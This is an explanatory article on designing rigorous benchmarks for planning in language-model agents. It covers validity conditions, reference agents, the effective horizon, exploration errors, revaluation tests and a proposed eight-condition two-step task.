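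*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sets two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent succeeds at the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the agent is scored as successful if and only if it succeeded. A test that hides planning breaks the first condition if an agent that can plan fails the task, and the second if the agent succeeds but gets no credit. The trip problems in Natural Plan broke outcome validity for models that counted travel days differently from the answer key.

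Evaluators must also guard against scores that are too high. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies a checklist based on these conditions to a test of agents that improve machine-learning methods. The agents cannot access the test data, a separate agent computes the scores, and another looks for cheating. These precautions prevent inflated scores, but they would not reveal a task that a good planner fails.

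### Running agents with known strategies

The evaluator next runs several reference agents, which are simple programs with known strategies. One plans, one uses model-free learning, one is greedy (it takes the action with the highest immediate reward) and one acts at random. All of them should get the same information as the language model and send their answers through the same harness. If a perfect planner scores badly, that points to a fault in the task or the scoring. This check would have exposed the unsolvable river crossings in the study by Shojaee and colleagues.

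If a non-planning agent scores as well as the planner, the score can't show that an agent plans. The original two-step task fails this check, and much longer tasks can too. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) examined 155 environments from common benchmarks for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. The environments, which included Atari games and small grid worlds, had deterministic transitions and lasted up to 200 steps.

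Laidlaw and colleagues scored each action by the average reward an agent would get if it took that action and then moved at random until the game ended. In about two thirds of the environments, always taking the action with the highest average was the best possible strategy. This can work in a maze, for example, because a random walker finds the exit more often from a square near it. Moves towards the exit therefore have higher averages, and an agent can choose them without planning a route.

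PPO, a widely used learning program, found the best strategy in 80 of the 104 environments with this property but in only 15 of the other 51. To measure how much searching an environment needs, Laidlaw and colleagues considered a program that tries every sequence of k moves and plays m random games after each one. With A possible actions per move, they define the effective horizon as:

H = k + log_A(m)

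H is based on the combination of k and m that requires the least computation while giving at least an even chance of finding the best strategy. For example, if there are four actions and the program needs k = 2 and m = 64, H is 2 + 3 = 5, where the 3 comes from 64 = 4³. The program then does about as much computation as trying every sequence of five moves. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. In nearly all the environments, a very small k was enough.

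These results show that a long game can require little lookahead, but not that a language model could play two thirds of such games well without planning. The program can need a great many random games, while a language model usually plays only a few. Computing H requires a complete map of the environment, and the measure doesn't cover stochastic environments. It also ignores an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one state to a similar one.

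A large H does not guarantee that planning helps. If only one long sequence of moves opens a lock, H roughly equals the number of moves. A planner given a description of how the lock works can open it, but one that has to guess the code does no better than an agent that doesn't plan. The evaluator therefore still has to run a planner with exactly the information the language model will have.

### Checking the score and the analysis against chance

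Planning also has to raise scores enough to show in a test of the intended length. The evaluator can check this by simulating the whole test 1,000 times and counting how often the planner outscores the best non-planning agent. If the planner wins only 600 times, a single test is weak evidence of which kind of agent took it. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

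An evaluator who intends to infer planning from choices needs to test the analysis by simulating agents with known strategies, hiding the labels and checking whether the analysis can identify each agent's strategy. The simulated agents should include some that the analysis was not designed for, such as the reward-as-cue agent or one that picks whichever ship the prompt mentions most often.

The error rates then show how much to trust a result. Suppose the analysis correctly identifies 90% of planners but also labels 20% of non-planners as planners. If half of all agents plan, about 82% of the agents it labels as planners do plan (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2)). If only one agent in ten plans, the figure falls to 33%.

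### Separating planning from knowledge and exploration

An agent can't plan with knowledge it doesn't have. The evaluator should therefore ask the language model where single actions lead, for example which planet ship A usually reaches. These questions might prompt the model to think about the consequences of its choice, so it is better to ask them in a separate run of the same model.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, show that an agent can know the rules of a task and still fail at it. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks described in text. Before training, it completed 15.6% of unfamiliar tasks. Rewarding it for predicting what would follow each action raised this to 31.8%, while rewarding it for completing tasks instead raised it to 71.9%. Using both rewards in turn raised it to 81.8%. Training the model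 to reproduce recorded outcomes word for word lowered it to 2.1%. Learning to predict outcomes can therefore help or harm an agent, depending on the training method.

Some tasks require agents to discover the rules themselves. A low score may then mean that the agent explored badly and never found out what it needed to know. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) splits the missing reward into two parts:

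missing reward = (best possible reward − best reward from what the agent found) + (best reward from what the agent found − actual reward)

For example, if 10 points are available and an agent finds places worth 6 but collects only 5, it loses 4 points to poor exploration and 1 to poor use of what it found. Only the 1-point loss shows how well the agent used what it knew, although good exploration may also involve planning.

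Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, measured both kinds of error in 13 models. Each agent searched a partly visible grid for the locations of tasks that it had to complete in a certain order. Symbols replaced the task names, so the agent could not guess the order from everyday knowledge.

The researchers counted moves that no reasonable strategy would produce, such as walking away from every useful location or repeating a loop. They called such a move an exploration error if the agent needed to find something new, an exploitation error if it needed to go to a location it already knew, and both if either would have been useful. The logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success between models, compared with 0.6% for exploitation errors.

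The design of the task largely explains this difference. An agent can't complete a task at a location it has never found, so poor exploration prevents success. An agent that explores too little can still make few exploitation errors, because it may walk efficiently to the few places it knows. The success rate in this task is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent uses its knowledge.

The exploration errors don't necessarily show bad planning either. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 an organised record of the map and the tasks, its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and its exploration errors fell by about four fifths. Much of its difficulty had come from keeping track of what it had already seen. The correlations are also based on only 13 models, and each agent's error rate depends on the situations its earlier actions led to.

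Comparisons with reference agents can show that a model falls short without showing why. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), programs with simple strategies for exploring and then using what they found beat the language models on every task and at every budget. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, also looked for the cause. They gave agents a fixed number of noisy measurements to find the best candidate in a simulated laboratory. On an artificial set of candidates, all five models made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy did.

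Three of the models spent most of their budget remeasuring the same candidates. Giving them a list of untried candidates reduced this, and two of them made much better choices on real protein data. The models had apparently run short of new candidates to test. A benchmark that reported only their final choices could have made this shortage look like a failure to weigh the value of another measurement.

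### Changing an outcome or a route

A revaluation test can reveal planning even if planning earned the agent no extra reward during learning. The agent first learns where its actions lead. The evaluator then changes either an outcome's value or a route to it, and checks whether the agent's next choice changes before it can learn from new rewards.

| Strategy | An outcome changes value | A route changes |
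|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choice adjusts at once | Choice adjusts at once |
| Stored predictions of where each action leads | Choice adjusts at once | Old choice continues at first |
| Model-free learning | Old choice continues at first | Old choice continues at first |

The second row describes the successor representation, which can be distinguished from planning only by changing the route. The test also needs changes that leave the best choice the same. Otherwise, with only two ships, an agent that switches after any news would look like a planner.

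*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a test of whether a language-model agent chooses actions for their outcomes or from habit. The agent learns through rewards to give certain responses to certain cues. One copy gets brief training and an identical copy gets long training. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless. The agent receives no feedback in the final test, so it can't learn from the test itself. An agent that chooses actions for their outcomes should stop giving the response that led to the worthless outcome, while an agent acting from habit should continue.

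An agent might also continue because it doesn't know which response leads to which outcome. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome. Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a test of this knowledge to their design. They expect the two explanations to predict different results:

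| Explanation for continuing | Brief and long training | Knowledge of outcomes | Blocking the link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak control by goals | Similar results | Poor | Agent still continues |
| Strong habit | Agent continues only after long training | Good | Agent stops |

The last column requires access to the network and a way to tell its habits from its goal-directed choices, and there may be no such way. Schulz and Scheuber also warn that a language model may produce the expected pattern because its training text describes these experiments. They suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result. If those models predict it correctly, the result can't be used to tell whether the tested model has a habit or is imitating what it has read.

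A study of habit needs both brief and long training, but an evaluator interested only in planning can use a simpler version. The evaluator can describe the environment in the prompt instead of training the agent, and can give the actions and outcomes unfamiliar names to make recall less likely.

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also separate learning from the later goal in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. In their WorldTest procedure, an agent first explores an environment without reward, resetting it as often as it likes. It then gets a task in the same environment or an altered version of it. Their benchmark has 43 small grid worlds, each with three tasks: filling in a hidden part of a scene, noticing when a rule changes, and bringing part of the grid into a given arrangement. The last tests planning. During exploration, the agent knows what kind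 of task will follow, but not which arrangement it will have to produce.

The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better than every model on all three kinds of task. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. The researchers chose the 80th percentile because many online participants make little effort.

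The models may have scored low on the planning task because they hadn't learned how the worlds worked, rather than because they planned badly. People reset every environment at least once and often repeated similar actions afterwards, as if to test an idea. Claude 4 Sonnet never used the reset in 31 of the 43 environments. Giving the models the rules before the planning task would show how much of the gap between them and people remains.

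The models also scored higher in stochastic worlds than in deterministic ones, although chance usually makes planning harder. The two groups contain different worlds, so the stochastic ones may have been easier in other ways. To measure the effect of chance, an evaluator needs a stochastic and a deterministic version of the same world.

### What success on many goals implies

An evaluator can extend a revaluation test by giving an agent many different goals in one environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that success on enough multi-step goals requires knowledge of where actions lead. In their proof, a goal consists of up to n steps that the agent has to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent may fail sometimes, but its chance of achieving each goal must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible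 agent. Someone who sees only which actions the agent chooses for which goals can then estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most:

√(2 × P × (1 − P) / [(n − 1) × (1 − δ)])

An agent's choices can reveal a probability without the agent stating it. Suppose an agent chooses between two tasks: trying to reach the red planet on at most 50 of its next 100 flights with ship A, or trying to reach it on more than 50. If ship A goes there 70% of the time, a competent agent picks the second task. As the observer raises the threshold in later offers, the agent switches to the first task when the threshold passes about 70, which reveals the odds of ship A reaching the planet.

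For a transition with P = 0.7 and an agent that never does worse than the best possible one (δ = 0), the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.20 when n is 11 and 0.06 when n is 101. Success on longer goals therefore requires more accurate knowledge. The theorem gives no useful limit when n is 1. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from even perfect success on goals that the agent must achieve with its next action. A short-sighted agent can succeed without knowing these probabilities, though it may know them.

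The proof assumes a finite environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent always acts the same way given the same situation and goal. Language-model agents rarely meet all these conditions. However, in an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the researchers recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error even though the agent failed completely on some goals.

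Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) covers agents that can't see the whole state, and shows that the result also holds for less general agents. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a related result, that agents that carry out instructions in language must have a predictive model of at least the part of the world that matters for those instructions.

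None of this proves that an agent plans. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that an agent has a world model, not that the agent uses it. An agent with an enormous table of the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem without ever looking ahead. Such a table is much less plausible if the environment is new and the prompt contains its only description. The agent then has to work out its actions from the description, so success on many goals in an unfamiliar environment is better evidence of planning than the same success in a familiar one.

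### A design with eight versions

An evaluator could combine these checks in a modified two-step task. In each game, a model chooses between two ships. Each ship starts a different chain of five flights, one ending at the red planet and the other at the purple planet. The prompt lists the connections in random order and states how many points each planet pays. The model chooses once and gets no feedback. All the names and connections change between games, so the model can't learn to favor a particular ship. To choose well, it has to follow a chain to its end and compare the planets' points.

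In the deterministic version, the last flight always reaches its usual planet. In the stochastic version, it does so 70% of the time and otherwise goes to the other planet. This would normally cut the payoff to planning to 40% of its original size. Making the difference between the planets 2.5 times as large cancels the reduction, so the evaluator can vary chance and payoff separately:

| Version | Points on the two planets | Average with the better ship | Average with a random ship |
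|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, high payoff | 11 and 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Deterministic, low payoff | 10.1 and 9.9 | 10.1 | 10 |
| 70/30, high payoff | 12.5 and 7.5 | 11 | 10 |
| 70/30, low payoff | 10.25 and 9.75 | 10.1 | 10 |

Each model plays all four versions with two reasoning budgets. With the short budget it names a ship immediately, and with the long one it can write several thousand tokens first. The evaluator then repeats these eight conditions with an instruction to plan ahead. A control instruction of the same length, such as a request to read carefully, would show whether any improvement comes from planning. Neither instruction should explain how to trace the connections.

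The main measure is how often the model picks the better ship, which doesn't depend on where the last flight happens to land. Three possible explanations for a model's behaviour predict different results:

| Condition | Hidden ability | Missing ability | Constant planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low payoff, long budget | Near 50% | Near 50% | Well above 50% |
| High payoff, long budget | Higher if payoff prompts planning | Near 50% | Same as at low payoff |
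| Told to plan, long budget | Higher | Near 50% | Little change |
| Short budget | Near 50% if the model needs to write | Near 50% | Lower if the model needs to write |
| 70/30 instead of deterministic | Little change in choices | Near 50% | Little change in choices |

Here, hidden ability means a model can plan but does so only under some conditions. If the instruction helps and a higher payoff doesn't, the model could plan but the payoff wasn't enough to make it do so. If only the longer budget helps, the short format left too little room to plan. A model that always plans could still seem not to if an evaluator looks only at points. If it picks the better ship in 90% of games, it averages 10.8 points at high payoff but only 10.08 at low payoff, barely more than it would get by choosing at random.

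About 150 games per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 75% correct choices. Separate runs should test whether the model can find single connections in the list and tell which planet gives the larger reward. The reward test matters because 10.1 and 9.9 may be harder to tell apart than 11 and 9, which would make an effect of the reward values look like a change in planning.

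If a model passes these tests but stays near 50% in every condition, it probably can't combine five connections within the budgets it had. Testing it on shorter chains would show how many it can combine. The design does not test whether a model can make a new plan after a surprise, because each game contains only one choice.

### Does adjusting a task bias the result?

An evaluator who keeps changing a task until a model appears to plan may eventually get that result by chance. If each version has a 5% risk of a false positive, 20 independent versions have a 64% risk of at least one. Publishing only the successful version would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

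The evaluator can avoid this by using only reference agents to adjust the task. The adjustments should make the planner succeed and the agents that don't plan fail. Before any language model plays, the evaluator then finalizes the task, the analysis and the result that would count as missing ability. If the models' behaviour later suggests another change, such as a clearer prompt, the evaluator needs to test it on new games and should report the earlier version too.

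These precautions don't make the task typical of ordinary work. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish an ability, what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from a disposition, what it does with its abilities intact. A task with a strong reward for planning, or an instruction to plan, measures the ability. To find out whether a travel-booking agent built on that model will look ahead, an evaluator should also test it on ordinary bookings without any instruction to plan, and report that result separately.
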